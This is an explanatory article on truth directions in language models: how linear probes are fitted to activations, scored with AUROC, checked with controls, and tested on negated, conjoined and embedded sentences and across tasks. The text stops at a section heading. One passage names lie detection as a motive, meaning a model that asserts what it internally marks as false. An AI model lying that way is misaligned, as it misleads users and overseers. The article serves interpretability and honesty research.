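# Truth directions in language models and whether they hold for new and embedded sentences

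## What a truth direction is and why embedded sentences test it

A language model predicts the next word of a text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. A truth direction is a line through the space of those activations along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers have found such directions with short factual sentences, as Marks and Tegmark did in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Most sentences people write are more complex because they contain "not", join one claim to another, or report what somebody thinks. A sentence that forms part of a larger one is an embedded sentence, and it is an open question whether a direction found on simple statements also separates true embedded sentences from false ones.

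Four sentences about Paris illustrate the problem. The right-hand column gives the correct output for a probe, a simple classifier that computes a truth score from activations.

| Sentence | Is it true? | What a probe that tracks truth should report |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | A high score |
| Paris is not in France. | No | A low score |
| Paris is in France and Paris is in Italy. | No | A low score, although the first half is true |
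| Mary believes that Paris is in Italy. | Depends on Mary | A score that follows the evidence about Mary |

With no information about Mary, a low score is reasonable for the sentence in the last row, because most people know that Paris is not in Italy. But it would be a mistake to score the sentence low simply because Paris is not in Italy. A tester can distinguish the two reasons by adding a sentence before it, for instance that Mary learned her geography from a misprinted atlas that put Paris in Italy. The full sentence about Mary is now probably true, while the sentence embedded in it is still false, so the score should rise.

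A probe can also score "Paris is in France" high merely because "Paris" and "France" often occur together. This probe would score "Paris is in Italy" low, so we couldn't distinguish it from a truth probe using only simple affirmative statements. But it would also score "Paris is not in France" high, even though that sentence is false.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list through a series of steps called layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network reworks the list at each position separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). The list at one position in one layer is called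 an activation, and in real models it has thousands of entries.

The activation at a given position can depend only on the text up to that position, and the model produces its next word from the final layer's activation at the last position. Laubrock (2026) explains this for readers from psychology in *Represented but misread*.

Researchers usually read the activation at a statement's last token, because activations at earlier tokens contain no information about later words. In "Paris is in Italy." the activation at "Paris" contains nothing about "Italy", so it cannot represent whether the statement is true. Only the activations at "Italy" and the full stop can include information from the whole statement, and many studies use the full stop.

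Choosing which position to read is harder with embedded sentences. In "Paris is in France and Paris is in Italy." the activation at "France" can hold the truth of the first clause but not of the second, which comes later. The activation at the final full stop could hold the truth of either clause, of the whole sentence, or all of these. A probe that reads there but picks up only the most recent clause will score this sentence low, which happens to be correct. If the clauses are swapped, the same probe will score the sentence high even though it is still false. "Mary believes that Paris is in Italy." presents a related difficulty because it ends in the same words as "Paris is in Italy." The activations at the two full stops can differ only to the extent that attention has carried information forward from "Mary believes that".

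### What a linear probe does

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that predicts whether a sentence is true using only the numbers in an activation, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

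score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here the x's are the d numbers of the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Researchers use labelled examples to set the weights so that true sentences tend to score high and false ones low. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with weights of 1 and 2 and a constant of 0. If "Paris is in France" produced the activation (3, 1), its score would be (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 5. If "Paris is in Italy" produced (−1, −1), its score would be (1 × −1) + (2 × −1) = −3.

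Geometrically, each activation is a point and the weights form an arrow, which is the truth direction. The score grows as the point lies further along the arrow. The score is restricted to a weighted sum because a weighted sum is far less able than a more powerful classifier to compute the truth of a sentence itself. A more powerful classifier might do so by combining raw facts about Paris and France, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

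### AUROC, and why a score near 0 is informative

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 9, 6 and 4, and three false ones score 5, 2 and 1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 4 and 5), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that guesses gets 0.5.

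An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every false statement scored higher than nearly every true one. This is far more informative than an AUROC of 0.5, because reversing the sign of the probe's weights would make it almost perfect. Laubrock describes this in terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one answer. A lean toward one answer shifts all scores equally and cannot reorder them, so performance below chance indicates that the evidence itself is in the wrong order.

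The association probe from the Paris example would produce this pattern. If it ignored "not", it would reach an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones, and pooling the two kinds in equal numbers would give 0.5. Negated statements therefore need a separate AUROC. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the probe had detected no signal, when it had detected a strong one that is reversed on negated statements.

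AUROC only compares scores with one another, but anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm must also fix a cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe prompts in four families of models. On a second, independent collection of prompts, the probes still had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84. But a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in the second, because those prompts scored lower overall.

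A score of 0.5 is also not always the right baseline, because the wording of a data set may reveal the answers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with classifiers that see only the words. They do little better than chance on most of the study's truth data sets, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the probes' scores there.

### How the truth of a whole depends on its parts

The first three Paris sentences follow a rule, and the rule is an instance of compositionality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what it means. Written as an equation:

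m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k))

F combines the parts e₁ to e_k into a larger expression, m assigns each expression its meaning, and G is the corresponding rule for combining the parts' meanings. Anyone who knows G and the meanings of the parts can work out the meaning of the whole, even if they have never seen that expression before.

For truth the rule is especially simple, because each part has one of two values. The value of the whole is a function of the values of the parts and of the operator, the word that modifies or joins them. With A and B standing for any two statements:

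| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

"Or" is inclusive here, so "A or B" is true when both parts are. If A is "Paris is in France" and B is "Paris is in Italy", the second row applies, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. Operators that have a table like this are truth-functional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines an operator as truth-functional if the truth values of the parts always determine the truth value of the whole.

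No such table exists for "believes that". "Paris is in Italy" and "Lyon is in Spain" are both false, yet Mary, with her atlas, may well believe the first and reject the second. The truth value of the embedded sentence therefore does not determine whether the belief report is true. "Necessarily" behaves in a similar way. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Someone is reading an encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true.

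Whether a belief report is true can depend on even finer differences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Lois Lane does not realise that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Both names refer to the same man, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must have the same truth value. But "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false.

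Belief reports are still compositional, but the rule that takes the parts to the whole needs more than "true" or "false" as its input. The philosopher Gottlob Frege, who first posed the puzzle, held that the truth of such a report depends on the sense of the embedded sentence, roughly the way it presents its subject. A probe direction that handles "not" and "and" by combining the truth values of the parts would therefore still have no way to handle "believes that".

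The truth of an embedded claim can also affect models' answers when it is irrelevant to the question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a test in which a user states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether X is true or false. Across ten models, accuracy was up to 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, but the gap varied greatly with the verb, and for one verb accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

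Tests with embedded sentences are useful because they can hold knowledge constant. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, trains probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tests them on negated statements about the same topic. Both sets draw on the same facts, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain a probe's failure on the negated set.

### Three questions to keep apart

Studies of truth in language models often run together three questions:

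1. Can a probe read the truth of the whole sentence from the activations?
2. Can a probe read the truth of each part?
3. Does the model use either of these to produce its answer?

Suppose a probe at the final full stop of sentences like "Paris is in France and Paris is in Italy" reliably separates true conjunctions from false ones. The truth of the whole sentence is then available at that point, but the model may not have worked it out from the truth of the parts. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a tiny language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would behave alike on those 100 sentences. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to distinguish compositionality as a property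 of a language from compositionality as a claim about what happens inside a speaker. Evans thought we could tell the two speakers apart by teaching them a new name in one sentence and seeing whether they understand it in others, or by looking inside them for the compositional structure.

The question about a sentence's parts is interesting for language models because we can look inside them. In *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026) propose a "linear compositionality hypothesis", under which models represent the truth of each conjunct and use it to build the truth of the conjunction.

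A model may not use the information that a probe can read. Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models, which had learned only to predict text, and in the versions of them that developers had trained further to act as assistants. On statements with and without negation, the probes read the truth perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models did not use this information in their answers. A model could also answer correctly without using the probe's direction. Researchers cannot tell whether a model uses the direction just by reading activations; they have to alter them and see whether the answer changes. Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

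### Why it matters

One reason to study truth directions is to detect lies. If a probe could show that a model internally marks a statement as false while asserting it, people could catch some lies that they couldn't detect from the text alone. Herrmann and Levinstein note that much of this research has that explicit aim. Such a probe would have to handle denials, qualifications and reports of other people's views, or it would flag honest denials and miss dishonest ones. The other reason is philosophical. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that to understand an AI system, one must know which propositions (contents that can be true or false) it represents and which attitude it takes to them. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one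 that represents "Don't kill humans".

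## How a truth direction is found and checked

Most studies of truth directions follow one procedure:

1. Write short statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the language model on every statement, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. Record the activation at the statement's last token in one layer.
4. Fit a probe to the activations and labels of some of the statements.
5. Test the probe on the remaining statements.

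Researchers worked out most of the choices in this procedure between 2022 and 2024, using models that are now several generations old, and current studies still rely on many of those choices. A poor choice can produce a direction that separates true from false test statements for reasons that have little to do with truth.

### The labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, could find no collection of clearly true and false statements on separate topics, so they built one with 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the sentences from a table of properties. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a value from another row to write the false sentence "The atomic number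 of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the scientific facts, and two people checked them.

Marks and Tegmark found some of these sentences confusing and wrote simpler ones from fixed templates. Their datasets became standard in the field.

| Data set | Example | Label | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | True | 1,496 |
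| Spanish–English translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | False | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | True | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | False | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 1,500 |
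| City disjunctions | It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that the city of Baghdad is in China. | True | 1,500 |

In these sets, each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries so that each country appears as often in false statements as in true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would mostly be true, because China has many large cities, and a probe could score well from the country's name alone. They also kept to cities of more than 500,000 people in well-known countries, so that a model would probably have learned the answers.

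The conjunctions needed a different adjustment, because if half of the component statements were true, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each component true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both are true half of the time. The components are independent of each other, but each is still correlated with the truth of the whole conjunction. A probe that detected only whether the second clause was true would reach an AUROC of about 0.79, because the second clause is true in every true conjunction and in about 41% of the false ones. A score near 0.79 is therefore no evidence that the activation contains the truth of the whole conjunction.

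True statements also tend to be more plausible as text. To separate truth from plausibility, Marks and Tegmark added 10,000 passages of non-factual text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did poorly on most of the truth sets, and did worse than chance on some where the true statements were less probable as text. The translation set alone would not have shown this, because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 on that set in the largest model they studied.

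*Social Priors* (2026) still uses the older datasets to fit its truth direction on Qwen3-32B, with 354 statements each from the cities set, the translations set and the negated versions of both. The paper studies how models come to trust other agents, and it uses these datasets because they are unrelated to that topic.

### Recording the activation

Marks and Tegmark end every statement with a full stop and read the activation there. They chose this position by patching. They ran a model on a false statement and on a version made true by changing one word, then copied the activation at a single position and layer from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that activation carried information relevant to the answer. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the full stop carried information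 about the whole statement. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it carried this information for statements about cities but not for translations, so the usual reading position can be wrong for a particular model and kind of sentence.

One alternative to using the last token is to take the largest value at any token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two methods in three recent models, using true and false answers to questions. The last token separated true from false answers better in all three.

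Researchers then usually centre the activations by subtracting their average, which removes whatever the statements have in common. Marks and Tegmark centre each data set separately, including those used only for testing. Centring cannot affect AUROC, since it shifts all the scores in a set equally. But it can inflate accuracy, because it moves the scores of a new set to lie around the cut-off. Someone using the probe on a single sentence has no average to subtract.

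### Fitting a probe to labels

Logistic regression is the most common way to set a linear probe's weights. It turns the score into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the centred activation, w is the list of weights, and w · x is the weighted sum introduced earlier. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The fitting program searches for the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training statements:

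−log p(true) for a true statement, and −log(1 − p(true)) for a false one

Azaria and Mitchell instead used a small neural network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units between the activation and the output. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this network has more than a million adjustable weights, whereas a linear probe has 4,096. The network can detect patterns that no weighted sum could, but it does not yield a truth direction. Its extra power also seems to matter little in capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares such a network with three linear probes on increasingly capable Llama models and finds negligible differences from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 onwards.

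Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler linear probe that requires no search. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The vector θ points from the average activation for false statements to the average activation for true ones, and the score of a new activation x is θ · x. This method is called mass-mean probing, after a similar shift that *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used to make a model's answers more truthful.

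A small example shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and four true and four false statements produce the centred activations below.

| Label | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Covariance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 2) | 20 | 13 |
| True | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| True | (2, −1) | 8 | 16 |
| True | (−1, −2) | −4 | 7 |
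| False | (1, 2) | 4 | −7 |
| False | (−2, 1) | −8 | −16 |
| False | (−2, −1) | −8 | −4 |
| False | (−5, −2) | −20 | −13 |

The true activations average (2, 0) and the false ones average (−2, 0), so the difference between them is θ = (4, 0). A statement's score is 4 times the first number in its activation, and the second number has no effect. The true statement scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a true and a false statement, which makes the AUROC 0.94. The exception is the pair in which the true statement scores −4 and the false one scores 4.

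The error arises because some other feature, perhaps the size of the city, raises or lowers both numbers together. The second number reveals how much of the first is due to this feature, and a better classifier would subtract that part. Marks and Tegmark's covariance-corrected probe does so:

p(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

The within-class covariance matrix Σ measures how much each number varies among statements with the same label, and how much the numbers vary together. In the example, its rows are (4.5, 3) and (3, 2.5). Multiplying θ by the inverse of Σ gives a direction proportional to (5, −6). The last column of the table uses these weights, and every true statement there scores above every false one.

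Yet (4, 0) better describes how truth changes the activations, because each true activation in the table is one of the false activations plus (4, 0). The corrected direction does better only because the second number happens to vary with the first. Suppose the two vary independently in another data set, and a true statement produces (2, 3). The corrected score is (5 × 2) − (6 × 3) = −8, which wrongly classifies the statement as false, while the difference-of-means score is 8, which is correct. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark use the corrected probe on held-out statements from the training set and the difference of means on every other set.

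Logistic regression is close to the corrected probe. Marks and Tegmark proved that the two directions coincide on average if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same shape. Real data sets complicate this, as Sadeghi and Becker point out. An activation has thousands of numbers and a data set often has fewer statements than that, so Σ has no inverse. They add a constant λ to each entry on the diagonal of Σ before inverting it:

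w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ θ, rescaled to length 1

In the example this direction is proportional to (2.5 + λ, −3). With λ = 0 it is the fully corrected direction, with λ = 27.5 it is proportional to (10, −1), and as λ grows further it approaches the plain difference of means. The two mass-mean probes are the ends of a continuous range. Logistic regression departs from this range when there are few statements and a line can perfectly separate the true ones from the false ones. With little or no penalty on large weights, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest true and false points.

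The choice of probe may matter little for classifying statements like those in the training set. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a logistic probe and a covariance-corrected probe to an early training checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, and the two probes' scores differ by at most 0.03 on eight two-way tests. The choice matters more when researchers try to change a model's behaviour by moving its activations, which works better with directions near the difference of means.

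### Finding a direction without labels

The earliest linear method used no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to extract a model's stored information about questions that people can't answer reliably. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

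They take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". The model processes both. A linear probe with a constant converts each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The fitting program then looks for weights that make two penalties small:

consistency penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

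confidence penalty = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make the first zero. Some sample values show why both are necessary.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

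The loss is this total averaged over all the questions. To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the average is 0.85.

A probe could reach zero loss without detecting truth, by giving every text that ends in "Yes" a probability of 1 and every text that ends in "No" a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues prevent this by centring the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, which removes the average difference between them.

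The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing every probability gives the same loss. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways on each test set and reported the higher figure. This choice required labels, although they describe a way to make it without them. Accuracy averaged 71.2% across ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one response, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

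A more serious objection is that other properties can flip along with truth within such a pair. For example, if the text mentions that Alice thinks cats are reptiles, one answer agrees with Alice and the other doesn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that once centring has removed the difference in wording, the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge. Labels reduce this risk, but only if the labelled statements vary enough to separate truth from these other properties. Marks and Tegmark later adapted the method to plain statements, pairing each statement about a city with its negation and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones.

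### Choosing the layer

A model produces an activation at the final full stop in every layer, and a probe can succeed in one layer and fail in another. Azaria and Mitchell tested probes on five of the 32 layers of OPT-6.7b. Average accuracy on topics absent from the probes' training data was 65% in the middle layer, 71% in the 20th and 64% in the last. They had been unsure which layer would work best, because the last layer should contain information about truth but is mainly used to generate the next token.

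Trying many layers and reporting the best can overstate how well a probe works, since some layer will do well by luck. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests probes on reworded statements, limits this problem by choosing the layer on the original wording and keeping it for the altered versions. Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, about 44% of the way through each model, and then checked ten depths. Averaged over three concepts, the chosen layer's AUROC was within 0.004 of the best in every model.

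Another method needs no probe. It compares how far apart the true and false averages lie with how widely the statements scatter around their own average:

ratio = between-class variance / within-class variance

In the worked example, the averages lie 2 units either side of the centre, so the between-class variance is 2² = 4. The two numbers' variances add up to a within-class variance of 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, so the ratio is 4/7, or 0.57. If another layer had the same scatter but averages twice as far apart, its ratio would be 16/7, or 2.3, and it would be the better choice. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* computes this ratio for every layer and several topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaks at layer 12, counting from 0. In the older Llama-2-7B, it has a clear peak only for translations, which suggests that no single layer separates true from false statements clearly on every topic.

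Patching identifies layers where changing the activation changes the answer, whereas the variance ratio picks the layer where true and false statements are easiest to tell apart. Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose layer 13 of LLaMA-13B. *Inference-Time Intervention* ranks individual heads, the separate attention units inside each layer, by how accurately a probe on each one classifies held-out examples.

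Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much results can depend on the choice of layer. They trained a logistic probe in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the plain cities statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated cities statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same procedure gave probes that worked on both kinds. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has a general truth direction by looking only at layer 7 or only at layer 16.

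Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated statements about cities. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and aligned in still deeper ones. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, based its two-direction account of negation on a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues argue that this account captures a stage in the transition.

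The best layer also varies with the kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in early layers for facts about cities, but only in much later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". A layer's high accuracy on held-out statements of one kind is therefore weak evidence that it is the right layer for another kind, and results from a single layer are hard to generalise.

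### Held-out statements and random weights

A linear probe with thousands of weights can usually fit the labels of a few hundred training statements perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless. Researchers therefore judge it on statements it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark train on 80% of a set and test on the other 20%, while Azaria and Mitchell hold out an entire topic. Another check is to shuffle the labels before training. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on most of the tests, including comparisons of numbers.

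A random split doesn't remove every shortcut. The "larger than" set uses the words for 45 numbers, and each number appears in 88 of the 1,980 statements, so nearly every held-out statement uses two numbers that also appear in the training statements. If the activation records which numbers a statement mentions and in which order, the probe can learn a value for each number and subtract the second from the first. The probe can do this with a weighted sum, even if the model never compared the numbers.

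One way to test for such shortcuts is to repeat the procedure on an untrained model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* does this by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. It trains four kinds of probe on the layer 12 activations for 70% of a set of statements about classes of animals, then tests them on the other 30%.

| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
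| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (a linear probe that maximises the gap between classes) | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The result shows that the separation depends on something the model learned in training. It rules out the possibility that the probes would produce a separation from whatever activations they receive. On this topic, it also rules out the possibility that they rely on cues in the wording that survive a pass through an untrained network.

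A probe can do well with trained weights and badly with random ones without detecting truth. The association probe from the Paris example would show this pattern, because a model learns which words go together only during training.

Results for one topic also don't carry over to others. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on untrained models scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three sets of numeric comparisons. The paper attributes these scores to a shortcut in which the probe learns a value for each number. This shortcut doesn't work for statements about an animal's class, such as "The whale is a mammal", because their truth depends on how the two words are paired. That may be why scores on those statements fell almost to chance. For numeric comparisons, a sensible baseline for a trained model is therefore closer to 0.9 than to 0.5.

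Even the mass-mean probe's 0.58 may have an explanation of this kind. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in untrained versions of three models and gets scores of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights. Its explanation is that similar tokens start with similar lists of numbers, and some of that similarity survives the random layers.

A more precise version of the control keeps those trained starting lists and randomises only the layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained model with 100 such copies, to check whether the gap between the model and the copies is large relative to the variation among the copies. In a test on geographical location, probes still explained 38% of the variance after the last random layer, because the tokens' starting lists already contained information about places. Probes on the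 trained model did clearly better by its final layers. For statements like "Paris is in France", this control would show how much of a probe's score comes from the starting lists for "Paris" and "France", and how much from what the layers compute.

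## Transfer to new topics, wordings and harder tasks

Researchers measure transfer by fitting a probe to one kind of statement and testing it, unchanged, on another. This is a harder test than using held-out statements of the same kind, because a shortcut that works for comparing numbers is unlikely to work for Spanish vocabulary.

### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark found the best early evidence for a general truth direction by training probes on statements about cities or on comparisons of numbers, with and without the opposite statements, and testing each probe on all their other data sets. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, every kind of probe trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the Spanish–English translations correctly. The number comparisons and translations share almost no vocabulary, and checking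 them takes different knowledge.

*How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) also uses its word-only classifiers to check this transfer. It trains them on the same statements as the probes and measures their accuracy on the new set. A probe has to beat this wording-only baseline before its score is evidence about the model.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
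|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The figures are accuracies of difference-of-means probes, and guessing would give about 0.5. In the first row, the probes' accuracy of 0.97 is about 94% of the way from the floor of 0.49 to a perfect score of 1.

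Wording doesn't explain the results in the first two rows. Plausibility is a more credible explanation for the first row, because true translations are also more probable as text. In the second row, however, a probe that tracked plausibility would do badly. For example, the statement that 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe' is true, but "giraffe" is an unlikely way to end it. Across the negated translations, truth and log probability have a correlation of −0.89 in the 70B model, yet the probe on that model reached 0.99.

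In the third row, the 13B model's accuracy is far below chance. The two sets contain the same pairs of numbers with opposite labels, so a classifier that has learned "a large first number means true" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the 13B probe did almost the same.

This can happen even if the model represents truth. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 if the larger number comes first in the statement and −3 if the smaller one does.

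| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on "larger than" | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, "larger than" | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| False, "larger than" | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| True, "smaller than" | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| False, "smaller than" | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

With only "larger than" statements, the difference of means is (2, 6). This direction depends mostly on the order of the numbers, so it classifies true "smaller than" statements as false and false ones as true. With both kinds of statement, order is no longer correlated with truth, and the difference of means is (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark gave this explanation in general terms, and their other results fit it. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data improved average transfer, even though most of the test sets did not involve numbers.

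### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

Marks and Tegmark deliberately left question answering out of their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" is neither true nor false under it. Much of the evidence against a general truth direction comes from studies of this kind of text, in which a model answers questions and a probe predicts whether its answers are correct.

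The two tasks differ in where the falsehoods come from. Marks and Tegmark wrote false statements about facts the models almost certainly knew. In the other task, the falsehoods are the model's own wrong answers, which it often gives because it lacks the right information. A probe may then have to rely on signs that the question is hard or that the model is unsure, and there is no strong reason to expect those signs to be the same in arithmetic and biology.

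Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied answers of this kind on seven data sets. Four cover general knowledge, one biology and two arithmetic. A separate language model compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained one logistic probe per data set on the activation at the end of the answer. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but they found similar patterns in two other models and at 75% of the models' depth.

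Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), while biology and arithmetic stood largely apart. To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and the pair that transferred best, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

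Some of these pairs overlap too much to be called orthogonal. Activations in this model have 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for directions fitted to three other sets of questions, on school science, biology and common misconceptions. Across five models, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most pairs had one within 0.17 of zero.

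Two further experiments by Azizian and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on cosines. In the first, probes trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. In the second, the researchers used labelled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions. This sum still did worse than an ordinary probe for the seventh task, so some of the information that predicts a correct answer there isn't captured by any combination of the other six directions.

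*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports better results with probes trained on plain statements, affirmative and negated, about six topics. The researchers tested these probes on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. One test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers supplied one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so the probes were still classifying text that the model had not written. On these pairs, the probes trained on plain statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Misleading context also had little effect on them. When the prompt contained five solved examples, they performed almost the same whether all five were correct or three were wrong.

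The other test uses 20 answers per question that the model generated for TriviaQA. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 36% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. A direction fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" therefore carries over to the model's own answers, but when used as a filter it still accepts most of the wrong ones.

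### Statements in unusual wording

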